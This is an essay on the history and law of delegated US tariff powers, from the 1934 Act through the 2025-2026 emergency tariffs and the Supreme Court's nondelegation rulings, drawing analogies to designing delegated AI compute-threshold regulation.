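The effect on trade was smaller than these figures suggest. Irwin estimates that the agreements made up to 1939 raised import volume by about 3.3 percent, while total import volume grew by 25 percent over the period. Gowa and Hicks compared imports from countries with and without agreements and found no increase in total American imports from the treaty partners, although imports of specific products from specific countries rose a lot.

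Hiscox also points out that Congress and the administration introduced new quotas while the agreements were lowering duties. In 1937, quotas on dairy products, beef, potatoes and lumber largely canceled what Canada had gained in its 1936 agreement. By 1939, a quarter of dutiable imports faced limits on quantity. The 1934 Act limited what the president could do with tariff rates but did not stop the government from protecting the same industries in other ways.

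### Duties fixed in dollars

Much of the fall in the average tariff happened without any change in the law. About two-thirds of dutiable imports were subject to specific duties, which are fixed amounts per pound, yard or dozen. If a product costs 20 cents a pound and the duty is 10 cents a pound, the duty is 50 percent of the price. If inflation doubles the price to 40 cents, the same duty is only 25 percent. Falling prices have the opposite effect, which is why the average tariff rose so steeply between 1929 and 1932.

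Irwin (1996), in *Changes in U.S. Tariffs*, set out to measure how much this mattered. Let *a* be the share of dutiable imports that pay specific duties, *s* the specific duty, *p* the price of the product, and *t* the percentage rate on all other imports. The average tariff is then

(1 − *a*)*t* + *a*(*s*/*p*).

Only the last part depends on prices. About 65 percent of imports paid specific duties, a typical specific duty was worth 35 percent of the product's value, and the average tariff was 34 percent. A 1 percent rise in prices should therefore lower the average tariff by 0.65 × 35 ÷ 34, or about 0.67 percent.

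Irwin then estimated the same relationship using data from 1865 to 1973, allowing the average tariff to shift with each of 12 tariff acts and rounds of agreements. Import prices are also used to calculate the average tariff, so errors in them could distort the result. He used changes in American wholesale prices to isolate the effect and again got an estimate of 0.67.

Irwin used the model to estimate how far the average tariff would have fallen if only prices or only tariff policy had changed. The actual fall between 1932 and 1954 was 80 percent. The agreements alone would have cut the tariff by 23 percent if prices had stayed at their 1932 level. Rising prices alone would have cut it by 56 percent if the 1930 duties had stayed in place. Prices therefore explain about 70 percent of the fall, which Irwin rounds up to three-quarters in his summary.

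That share depends on the dates. A comparison starting in 1932 gives prices a large role because they were then close to the bottom of a severe deflation. In Irwin's model, agreements and prices have roughly equal effects between 1931 and 1948, which matches the Tariff Commission's rough judgment in 1948. Agreements account for about two-thirds of the fall between 1934 and 1939, while prices account for more than 80 percent of it from 1945 to 1967. Irwin also concedes that Congress or the president might have cut rates further if inflation had not been lowering the tariff.

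Buzard and colleagues instead recalculated each product's tariff at 1933 prices. The average tariff across products fell from 48.6 percent in 1930 to 24.4 percent in 1947 at current prices, but only to 31.8 percent at constant prices. Roughly 70 percent of the decline therefore remains after removing inflation, and the bilateral agreements account for at least half of what remains. This result is much more favorable to the 1934 Act than Irwin's, partly because Buzard and colleagues stop in 1947, before several more years of inflation. They also give every product equal weight, while Irwin's average gives more weight to the products the country imported most. Both measures are valid, but Irwin's is closer to what importers actually paid, and theirs is closer to what negotiators did.

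The effect also occurred before the 1940s. Greenland and Lopresti (2021) found that between 1900 and 1940, price changes acting on specific duties moved average industry tariffs by as much as 6.5 percentage points in five years.

Congress could have stopped the erosion by converting specific duties into percentages. Irwin found no sign that members in the late 1940s and early 1950s were generally aware of the problem or much concerned about it, although the Tariff Commission had described it in a published report. He suggests that policymakers had little reason to act because they already wanted lower tariffs, and inflation was lowering them. Buzard and colleagues found no systematic move by negotiators from specific duties to percentages.

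By 1958, someone had apparently noticed that inflation was eroding specific duties. That year's renewal let the president, when raising a duty, convert a 1934 specific duty into its percentage equivalent and set the new rate up to 50 percent above that. If officials calculated the equivalent at 1934 prices, they could have restored protection that inflation had removed. But the provision applied only when the president chose to raise a duty, so inflation kept eroding the other specific duties.

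A law can therefore set an exact number and strictly limit changes to it without controlling the number's effect. Inflation alone cut the average tariff by more than half between 1932 and 1954, a larger cut than Congress let the president make to any duty under a single grant of authority. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP has the same weakness. Inflation pushed tariffs in one direction for two decades, but the effect of a compute threshold drifts in two directions at once, so nobody can count on the drift to help.

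### Why the program survived

Inflation explains much of the fall in tariffs but not why Congress left the negotiated cuts alone. Democrats lowered tariffs in 1894 and 1913, and Republicans raised them again in 1897 and 1922. But when Republicans regained control of Congress in 1947 and 1953, they kept the trade agreements.

One common explanation is that Congress had learned from Smoot-Hawley. When members set tariffs themselves, they could trade votes for duties that protected their own districts, a practice called logrolling, and consumers across the country paid for all of those duties. The president answers to the whole country, so he should care more about those costs. On this view, Congress gave him the power in order to restrain itself. *America and Trade Liberalization* (2014) calls it conventional wisdom that delegation sheltered Congress from constituents and, after a close study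 of the tariff schedule, proposes revising that belief.

The voting record is hard to reconcile with this account. Unpublished 1994 work by Karen Schnietz, which both Hiscox and Irwin use, compared how the same members voted on Smoot-Hawley and on the 1934 Act. By Hiscox's count, only 9 of 225 House members moved toward freer trade. Irwin gives 6 of 178, all Democrats. The change was in which party held the seats. Hiscox adds that Republican presidents before 1934 had been just as protectionist as their party in Congress, so members had no reason to expect any president to favor lower tariffs.

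Schnietz argues that the Democrats wanted to make their tariff cuts hard to reverse. The next majority could undo an ordinary tariff act, but a Republican Congress that raised a negotiated duty would be breaking a deal with a foreign government and risking retaliation against American exports. The 1934 Act also needed only a simple majority, while a treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate. This explanation fits the almost perfectly partisan vote in 1934 and the Democrats' earlier experience. It explains later events less well, because either government could eventually leave an agreement, and Irwin points out that Republicans could easily have dismantled the system if they had returned to power in the 1930s.

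Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast (1997), in *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy*, put more weight on reciprocity, the requirement that American tariffs come down in exchange for lower tariffs abroad. In their model, each politician has a preferred level of American tariffs and wants foreign tariffs to be as low as possible. A bill that cuts only American tariffs can go no lower than the swing voter in Congress will accept, but that voter will accept a deeper cut if the bill also promises lower foreign tariffs. For example, a swing voter who would otherwise refuse any American tariff below 35 percent might accept 25 percent if another country halved its duties on his state's exports.

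In the longer-term part of the model, exporters grow and gain political weight as agreements open foreign markets, while industries that compete with imports shrink and lose it. Politicians in both parties then come to prefer lower tariffs. To test this, Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast examined House votes on trade bills in 1953 and 1962 and found that members whose districts depended more on exports were more likely to support liberalization.

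Hiscox thinks this explanation is wrong about why exporters were strong. He calculated how much of each state's income came from the country's eight leading export products and its eight leading import-competing products, and took the median for each party's House members. In the late nineteenth century the parties were far apart, with Democrats representing exporters and Republicans representing industries that wanted protection. The gap began closing quickly around the 1920s, well before the agreements could have had any effect. The Second World War then wrecked the industries of Europe and Asia. Even American textile and shoe makers had an export boom, and for a few years they faced little foreign competition.

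He also disputes the claim that protectionist industries faded away. They kept lobbying, often successfully, and studies of congressional votes suggest that their influence increased. Democrats later moved toward protection while Republicans moved away from it. In 1974 House Democrats voted 124 to 115 against a new grant of trade authority, and Republicans voted 163 to 19 for it. If trade steadily created its own supporters, Democrats should not have moved toward protection.

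The party votes that Hiscox collected show roughly when Republicans changed their position. About 3 percent of House Republicans who voted supported renewal in both 1937 and 1940. By 1940 the United States had agreements with 21 countries that accounted for over 60 percent of its trade, so six years of reciprocity had changed almost no Republican votes. Support jumped to 74 percent in 1943, dropped to 19 percent in 1945, when the bill included new power to cut tariffs, and reached 57 percent in 1949. This pattern fits an effect of the war better than a gradual growth of export interests under the 1934 Act.

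But Hiscox's measure does not explain the 1934 vote well. By his own figures, the two parties' constituencies differed only slightly by then, yet the House voted almost entirely along party lines. Party tradition, or the wish to lock in a policy, must have mattered in a way that each state's industrial makeup does not reflect. His argument also does not explain why Congress kept using reciprocal agreements when it could have cut tariffs directly.

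Irwin and Randall Kroszner examined the Republican conversion more closely in work circulated in 1997 and published in 1999. In the 1945 Senate vote, 15 Republicans supported renewal and 21 opposed it. The supporters tended to come from states whose producers were more export-oriented than average. This is good evidence that exporters mattered, but it fits both explanations. Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast would say that reciprocity gave those producers a reason to defend the law, and Hiscox would say that the war had given them customers. To separate the two, we would need to know how export-state Republicans would have voted on a tariff cut that offered nothing from abroad, and Congress never held such a vote.

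Nzelibe (2016) argues in *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution* that delegation and reciprocity were products of interest-group politics, not an escape from it, and that politicians had used both before to secure protection. The flexible tariff of 1922 supports the second claim, since presidents mostly used it to raise duties. The 1934 hearings are harder to reconcile with his argument. The House committee heard 1,131 witnesses on Smoot-Hawley and only 17 on the 1934 bill, seven of them from the administration. Few groups lobbied, probably because nobody knew which duties would change. The low turnout suggests that organized exporters were not the main force behind the original law, but it does not refute Nzelibe, since parties can serve their usual supporters without hearing from them.

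Supporters of renewal were much more visible by 1945. They included the Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation, the American Bankers Association and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation with over six million members. About 80 percent of the testimony at congressional hearings in the following years still favored protection, but much of it came from narrow industries such as milk, mushrooms and wool.

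The choice of department also helped lower tariffs. Roosevelt's foreign trade adviser, George Peek, opposed Hull's approach until he resigned in November 1935. Hull's State Department then controlled the program, and it was less exposed to pressure from domestic industries than the Commerce Department would have been. A different department could have used the same statute to make fewer and smaller cuts.

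The most convincing account probably combines these explanations. Democrats passed the 1934 Act because they wanted lower tariffs that would last. Reciprocity then gave exporters a stake in the system, and World War II made them numerous enough in Republican states to protect it.

### Whether the design needs organized beneficiaries

Of the explanations for why delegation worked, the idea that it freed Congress from logrolling has the weakest support in the voting record. This is unfortunate, because delegation that worked this way would not need organized supporters. The president would weigh costs that individual members ignored, and an agency that set AI rules could do the same for the public even if no group lobbied for it.

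Schnietz's account depends on there being someone who would object if the policy were reversed, though not necessarily a domestic lobby. In the tariff program, foreign governments would object. An agency that changes a compute threshold on its own has no such partner, and later officials can change the number back. An international agreement on thresholds might create such partners, but it would also make quick technical corrections harder.

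Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast consider organized beneficiaries essential, but argue that the law can create them. Exporters had little reason to campaign for lower American tariffs until the 1934 Act linked those tariffs to foreign ones. A similar AI law would need to give some group a concrete benefit that depended on the agency keeping its power. Developers just above a regulatory threshold would gain if the agency raised it, so they might well support renewal, but they would have no such reason if the agency lowered it.

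Hiscox's account is more discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the design, because it attributes the program's survival to a war and to changes in party constituencies, which no drafter controlled. In Irwin and Kroszner's evidence, survival also depended on where the beneficiaries lived, because support from exporters in Democratic states would not have saved the program from a Republican majority.

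Nzelibe's argument suggests that a power with no organized beneficiaries may later gain them, because the groups with the most at stake will learn to use it. The 50 percent limit left presidents as free to raise duties in the 1920s as to cut them after 1934.

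## Later tariff powers with looser limits, 1962 to 2026

Under the 1934 Act, the president could change a tariff only to carry out an agreement with another country. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 and the Trade Act of 1974 also let presidents raise tariffs on their own. Congress created the four main powers for different problems, and their limits vary a lot.

| Power | What has to happen first | Limit on the rate | Time limit |
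|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232 (1962) | The Commerce Department investigates and finds a threat to national security | none | none |
| Section 201 (1974) | The International Trade Commission investigates and finds serious injury to an industry | 50 percentage points above the existing rate | four years, or eight with an extension; the duty must fall in steps |
| Section 122 (1974) | The president finds a serious international payments problem | 15 percent | 150 days, unless Congress extends it |
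| Section 301 (1974) | The US Trade Representative investigates, consults the other government and finds an unfair practice | none | four years, renewable |

Section 201 is the successor to the escape clause, and the International Trade Commission is the renamed Tariff Commission. Section 201's limits come closest to those of 1934, but its cap on duty increases is looser. The 1934 Act capped increases at 50 percent of the existing duty, so a 10 percent duty could have risen to 15 percent. Section 201 allows an increase of up to 50 percentage points, so the same duty can reach 60 percent.

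Congress wrote section 122 after President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on most imports in 1971. The section requires no investigation, but it tightly limits the tariff's rate and duration. The text does not clearly address whether a president can let a tariff lapse after 150 days and then proclaim a new one. The 1934 Act has a similar gap around "existing rate."

Section 301 covers foreign trade practices that are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any trade agreement, so the finding is not much harder to make than the 1934 Act's finding of undue burden. The procedure is more demanding, because the US Trade Representative (USTR) has to collect comments and hold hearings. But officials can sometimes expand an action without starting a new investigation. In 2018 the Trump administration investigated China's treatment of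 American technology and put tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods. It then added much longer lists of products by "modifying" that first action. Importers filed more than 3,600 cases against the additions, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, upheld them in *HMTX Industries LLC v. US* (2025).

### Fast track

The 1934 method suited tariffs because Congress could limit a rate with a percentage. By the 1960s governments were also bargaining over other trade barriers, such as how customs officers value goods, and a percentage cannot limit a valuation method. In the Kennedy Round of GATT talks, which ended in 1967, American negotiators promised to stop valuing some imported chemicals at the price of the competing American product. They also signed a code on antidumping duties, which countries charge on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Congress never passed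 the valuation change, and in 1968 it told officials to follow existing American law wherever the antidumping code conflicted with it. Other governments then had little reason to make another such deal.

Congress adopted fast track in the Trade Act of 1974 to reassure foreign governments. Congress sets objectives, the president negotiates, and each house then votes yes or no on a bill to carry out the finished agreement. Members cannot amend the bill, and senators cannot filibuster it. Congress may still reject the whole agreement, but a foreign government knows that Congress will not rewrite the terms it made concessions to get.

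Congress used fast track to approve 15 of the 16 free trade agreements the United States made between 1985 and 2020, all but the one with Jordan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). Some fast-track laws also let the president proclaim limited tariff cuts without a later vote. The 2015 law required him to determine first that existing duties were "unduly burdening and restricting" trade, a phrase that goes back to 1934. That law expired in July 2021, and Congress had not replaced it by September 2025. Presidents of both parties kept making trade deals but did not submit them to Congress.

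For AI safety duties, fast track may be a better model than the 1934 Act, since a percentage can't cap an audit requirement either. An agency could draft a set of duties, and Congress could vote on the whole set by a deadline. Industry groups could not then weaken the set clause by clause, but each new set would still need a vote, which the 1934 Act was designed to avoid. Either house could also suspend the deadline, because each controls its own rules. The House did this in 2008 for a trade agreement with Colombia.

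### What counted as national security

Presidents had used section 232 mostly to restrict oil imports until March 2018, when Trump used it to put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, including metal from allied countries. The Defense Department had told the Commerce Department that the military needed only about 3 percent of American production of each metal. But section 232 also directs officials to consider the economic welfare of individual industries, so they can treat ordinary commercial decline as a threat to national security.

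The list of products subject to section 232 tariffs grew quickly in Trump's second term. The law firm Wiley's *Tariff Tracker* (2026) includes cars, copper, timber, school buses and drones. The rate on kitchen cabinets and bathroom vanities is 25 percent and will rise to 50 percent on January 1, 2027. The default rate on patented drugs is 100 percent.

The exceptions suggest that officials were often bargaining over something other than defense. Drug companies pay no tariff if they have agreements with the government on prices and on moving production to the United States. The tariff is 10 percent on British drugs and 15 percent on Japanese ones. An official could reasonably argue that an ally is a safer supplier than a rival, which would justify some of the differences between countries. The connection between a company's drug prices and national security is harder to see. In July 2026 Trump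 found that imported airliners and jet engines threatened national security, but he imposed no tariff and gave negotiators 180 days to reach agreements.

Section 232 also allows restrictions other than tariffs. Since December 4, 2026, importers of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, have had to show that it will sell for at least $21 a kilogram or that a qualifying older contract covers it.

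### The emergency tariffs of 2025

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies when a president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president may then block or regulate a wide range of transactions, including imports. The act does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose them before 2025. Early that year, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed that IEEPA let him respond to both with tariffs.

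The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recounts the tariffs that followed. Trump put a 25 percent duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China, then doubled the Chinese rate to 20 percent a month later. In April he announced "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10 percent on all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries, including 34 percent for China. Less than a week later he raised China's reciprocal rate to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent. Added to the earlier 20 percent tariff, which was imposed over drug trafficking, this brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. Under the 1934 Act, a 34 percent duty could have risen to 51 percent at most, and only as part of an agreement with China.

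Trump read IEEPA as setting no limit on the tariff rate, so he could also use it for aims that had little to do with trade. Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker* lists a 40 percent "free speech" tariff on Brazil and tariff threats against Mexico over Rio Grande water and against several European countries for sending troops to Greenland. Trump withdrew the Greenland threat after four days.

### After the Supreme Court's ruling

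On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, so the government had to refund the tariffs importers had paid under it. Monthly tariff revenue had peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025. In June 2026, refunds exceeded collections by $25.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026).

Within hours of the ruling, Trump announced a replacement, a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world under section 122, which no president had used for tariffs before. Small businesses sued again. In May the Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 that this tariff was also illegal because, as the magazine Reason reports, Trump had not identified a balance-of-payments deficit of the kind section 122 covers. The dispute is over whether the law's phrase "fundamental international payments problems" includes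 trade deficits. The administration contends that it does, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026).

The May ruling that the tariff was illegal helped only the State of Washington and two companies (Willson International, *Section 122 Tariffs Ruled Unlawful*), and everyone else kept paying. In June an appeals court let the government continue collecting the tariff and thought the government was likely to win. The appeal was still undecided when the tariff reached its 150-day limit and expired on July 24, so for a measure this short, the time limit restrained the president more than the lawsuit did.

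On the day it expired, new tariffs took effect under section 301. USTR had accused 60 economies, which supply 99 percent of American imports, of doing too little to keep out goods made with forced labor. Most of these economies now face an extra tariff of 10 or 12.5 percent, with exemptions for many products. Challengers call the forced-labor finding a pretext. In October they were still arguing in the Court of International Trade that USTR's report did not meet the statute's requirements, according to Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*.

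Trump also used section 338 of the 1930 Act, the power to act against countries that discriminate against American trade. From August 22 he put 50 percent duties on selected Canadian goods, in disputes over vehicles, alcohol and dairy products. Canada retaliated against $27.6 billion of American goods, and in September Trump banned some Canadian products.

On November 25, USTR proposed another set of section 301 tariffs, this time on 14 economies that it accuses of building more factory capacity than demand justifies. The table compares the proposed rates with the emergency tariff rates in force when the Supreme Court ruled. The emergency rates come from Reed Smith and the proposed rates from China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026).

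| Economy | Emergency tariff, February 2026 | Forced-labor tariff, from July 2026 | Proposed excess-capacity tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15%, including ordinary duty | 10%, including ordinary duty | 15% |
| Japan and South Korea | 15%, including ordinary duty | 12.5%, including ordinary duty | 15% |
| Indonesia | 19% | 10% | 18% |
| Thailand | 19% | 12.5% | 18% |
| Vietnam | 20% | 12.5% | 20%, or up to 35% without a deal |
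| China | 20% (two tariffs of 10%) | 12.5% | 20%, with a threat of 40% |

The proposed tariffs still need public comments and a hearing, and will not take effect before January 2027. They will be added to existing duties only for China, according to *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026).

### Substitution between statutes

The proposed rates are very close to the ones the Court struck down. Section 122 worked as written. The rate stayed below 15 percent and the tariff ended on time, but many importers began paying a similar tariff under another section. A cap in one statute limits the executive only if no other statute allows the same result.

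The same thing happened on a smaller scale with solar panels. In 2018 Trump put a 30 percent section 201 tariff on imported solar cells and panels. It fell in steps to about 14 percent and ended in February 2026 after eight years, the maximum under section 201. In December a 15 percent tariff on the same imports took effect under section 232, which sets no time limit.

Presidents can also choose the looser power from the start. In 2025 Trump described trade deficits as an emergency and used IEEPA, although section 122 already allowed a capped tariff for payments problems. The executive has sometimes limited imports without using a tariff statute. Around 1970 it persuaded foreign steel producers to limit their exports "voluntarily", on the understanding that the United States would not impose its own restrictions. The Congressional Research Service recounts that an appeals court allowed this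 in 1974, though a dissenting judge argued that it bypassed the safeguards Congress had put in its import laws.

Substituting section 301 limits how quickly and broadly the executive can act, though. The excess-capacity investigation took eight months, and its tariffs would cover only some of each country's goods. Under section 301, Trump cannot raise a rate from 34 to 125 percent in a week. Sarah Bianchi, a former US trade official, told the Associated Press that the change meant "less uncertainty but not no uncertainty" for business.

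An AI law with a strict limit on threshold changes would have the same weakness if an older statute let the executive impose similar requirements on developers. Congress could make the new law the only one under which the executive can impose such requirements, but it would then need to ensure that the law let the executive act fast enough in a real emergency.

### The case for broad powers

The government's best argument for broad powers is that they let it act quickly. A long public procedure gives advance notice to the people it is meant to restrain. Before the polysilicon measures began in December, the Commerce Department had to limit some importers for more than two months to prevent stockpiling. An AI developer could similarly rush to finish a training run before a lower threshold took effect.

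The other argument for looser limits is that they give the president leverage in trade negotiations. Wiley lists agreements or joint statements with about 20 trading partners since May 2025, compared with 16 agreements in the first three years of the 1934 program. Some of the new deals are only outlines, and many set how far American tariffs will rise, whereas the 1934 agreements lowered them. But other governments did make concessions, and the deals survived the loss of the tariffs that had helped produce them. In ABC News' *Trump admin proposes new tariffs on China, EU* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer says the new rates maintain those deals.

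Using tariffs as leverage did not always work. Trump delayed the Canadian duties for three days in August because he expected a concession, but the talks collapsed. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the latest proposals will hurt American efforts to reduce excess capacity. The United States also bore about 90 percent of the cost of the 2025 tariffs, according to a New York Fed estimate cited by Almazora.

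Unlimited power can also weaken a negotiator's promises. South Korea and the European Union both negotiated a 15 percent rate on their cars, and in 2026 Trump threatened each with 25 percent. A government that expects such threats after a deal has less reason to make concessions. The 1934 Act gave the president a weaker threat, but trading partners could calculate the worst the president could do under it.

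## What the Supreme Court allows Congress to delegate

The Constitution gives federal lawmaking power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to anyone else. The Supreme Court has never read the doctrine literally enough to rule out the 1934 Act, and it worked out much of the doctrine in tariff cases.

### From sugar to canned tuna

The McKinley Tariff of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter the country without duty. If a country that exported them charged duties on American goods that the president considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", he had to suspend the exemption for that country and apply rates Congress had written into the act. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers argued that this made the president a lawmaker. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had made the decision and the president only identified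 the event that triggered it. This slightly understated the president's role, since he had to judge whether foreign duties were unreasonable, but he could not choose the American rate.

The flexible tariff of 1922 let the president change duties according to a cost formula. J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co., which imported barium dioxide, challenged President Coolidge's increase in the duty on it. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may delegate if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. The Court accepted the cost formula as such a principle, although it had proved almost unworkable.

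The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power only twice, both times in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review. Both cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. One provision let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas, without guidance on when to do so. Another let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. The rulings came within a year of the 1934 Act, which also gave the president little guidance within its limits. The Court never ruled on whether the 1934 Act delegated too much.

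A lower court, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, upheld the 1934 Act in 1959 in *Star-Kist Foods v. United States*. Star-Kist, an American tuna canner, had challenged the duty on imported tuna in brine, which the 1943 agreement with Iceland had halved. It argued that Congress had given away its lawmaking power and that the agreement was really a treaty, which the Senate should have approved. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that Congress must state a policy, tell the president when he may act, and confine his discretion in some way, but need not give him a formula. It thought the Act's purpose clause, required finding and percentage limit were enough. By then the program was 25 years old and a ruling against it would have upset dozens of agreements, which probably weighed against Star-Kist.

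### The current test

The current version of the test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers. Congress never capped the total, and the challengers argued that a power to raise money needs a numerical limit. The Court refused, 6 to 3, to create a special rule for raising revenue. Under Justice Kagan's majority opinion, Congress must make clear both the policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

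Kagan also explained why a number is a poor test of whether a delegation is lawful. Under a numerical test, a statute with tight limits stated in words would fail, while one with an absurdly high cap would pass. The 50 percent limit in the 1934 Act was good evidence of a boundary, but an AI law could survive without a numerical limit. Such a limit would also do little to support the law if it let an agency multiply or divide its threshold by a million.

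The more power Congress delegates, the more guidance it must give, so it has to say more when an agency's decisions will affect the whole national economy. Justice Kavanaugh stressed this principle in a separate opinion, according to the Yale regulation blog Notice & Comment. Even for decisions of that scale, the Court has accepted fairly general words. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set national limits on air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health". An instruction to keep a compute threshold low enough to catch models that pose a serious risk of mass casualties would give about as much guidance.

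The FCC case also involved a private company that helped run the fund. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court held that the arrangement was lawful because the company gave only non-binding advice and the FCC made the decisions. An AI agency could likewise ask an industry standards body to propose a new threshold, but the agency would be safer making the final decision itself.

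Some lawyers still hope for a stricter doctrine. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay from the Cato Institute, argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a statute on nondelegation grounds. That is true, but the Court has not done so in 90 years, so a drafter has more reason to worry about how courts will read a statute than about whether they will strike it down.

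### The ruling on the emergency tariffs

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* by interpreting a statute. It held, 6 to 3, that IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property does not cover tariffs.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government could not point to any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. IEEPA also uses "regulate" for exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), only the parts of Roberts's opinion that a majority joined are binding precedent.

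Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that relied on the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency or president needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of great economic or political importance. The Court had used it in 2023 to stop the Education Department from canceling $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" the rules of loan programs. The stakes were much higher in the tariff case, where the government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and that the resulting trade deals could be worth $15 trillion.

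Roberts then compared IEEPA with the statutes that do delegate tariff powers. He argued that Congress had written those grants in explicit terms, with caps on the rate, time limits and demanding procedures, and his examples included sections 122 and 301. The statutes are less uniform than this suggests. Section 232 has no cap or time limit, and Roberts dealt with it in a footnote, where he pointed to its required investigation. His list omits the 1934 Act, which fits his description better in every respect except its thin procedure.

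Only three justices voted for that passage, but all six in the majority joined a part of the opinion that contains a shorter version of the comparison, and Kagan made the same point in her own opinion. The six disagreed about how to use the comparison, with Roberts treating it as a reason to demand unusual clarity and Kagan treating it as ordinary evidence of what Congress meant.

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the major questions doctrine was unnecessary. IEEPA's nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", can each apply to eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible actions. She observed that it would be odd for "regulate importation" to raise revenue when none of the other 98 does. Jackson added that the committee reports on IEEPA described a power to freeze and control foreign property.

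| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applies, and IEEPA is not clear enough |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Does not apply to foreign affairs, and IEEPA is clear enough anyway |

Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch regards it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional powers, much as courts once required a company's agent to show express authority for an unusual deal. Barrett sees it as part of reading words sensibly in context. In her example, parents give a babysitter a credit card and tell her to make sure the children have fun, and she takes them to an amusement park for two days. Barrett thinks we know from common sense that the babysitter went too far. Gorsuch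 replied that the children presumably did have fun, so only a rule about borrowed authority can explain why she was wrong to take them. Barrett would accept less obvious signs of permission than Gorsuch would, which affects how explicitly Congress needs to draft a delegation.

In the main dissent, Kavanaugh argued that tariffs have always been a normal way to regulate imports. The Nixon administration had defended its 1971 surcharge under an earlier statute with the same wording, and an appeals court had upheld it two years before Congress passed IEEPA. Kavanaugh also found it strange that, under the majority's ruling, the president could use IEEPA to block every import from China but not to charge a $1 tariff on them. He predicted that the ruling might not restrain presidents much, because other statutes would support similar tariffs. The tariffs proposed since then suggest he was largely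 right.

### Whether the latitude comes from foreign affairs

Courts may have accepted broad tariff delegations because tariffs fall on foreign goods and the president conducts relations with foreign governments. If so, the 1934 Act is weak authority for a law about how a company in California tests its AI models. Three of the opinions in *Learning Resources* give different answers on this point.

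Thomas thinks that Congress's only truly legislative powers are those to make rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property. In his view, Congress cannot delegate these powers but may delegate the rest. He includes the power to set tariffs among those it may delegate because he believes the founders regarded importing goods as a privilege, and the government may charge for a privilege as it charges for entry to a park. His evidence includes the many trade powers that early Congresses gave to presidents, such as those in the 1794 embargo act, which supporters of the 1934 bill had also cited.

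Gorsuch replied that the Constitution lists Congress's powers without marking any as transferable. He noted that an early House of Representatives refused to let the president choose postal routes, even though postal routes deprive nobody of life, liberty or property. He also doubted that the colonists who threw taxed tea into Boston Harbor saw tariffs as a matter for the king. Thomas answered that the early debates are hard to reconcile with the laws Congress then passed. A year earlier, Gorsuch had been less definite, writing in his *Consumers' Research* dissent that tariffs and domestic taxes might "present different contexts" for delegation.

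Gorsuch accepts that Congress has extra latitude to delegate only where the president has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces. The government had conceded that the president has no such power to impose tariffs in peacetime. On this view, foreign affairs cannot explain why tariff delegations are lawful.

Kavanaugh would give the president more discretion in foreign affairs generally. He argued that Congress deliberately writes foreign affairs statutes broadly because it cannot foresee what a negotiation or crisis will require. He added that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to such a statute. He relied on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), which upheld a presidential ban on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay and distinguished "external" from "internal" affairs. Gorsuch answered that the statute in that case covered one class of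 goods and two countries at war, and required the president to make a finding and consult other governments. A delegation that narrow would probably have been lawful without any special rule for foreign affairs.

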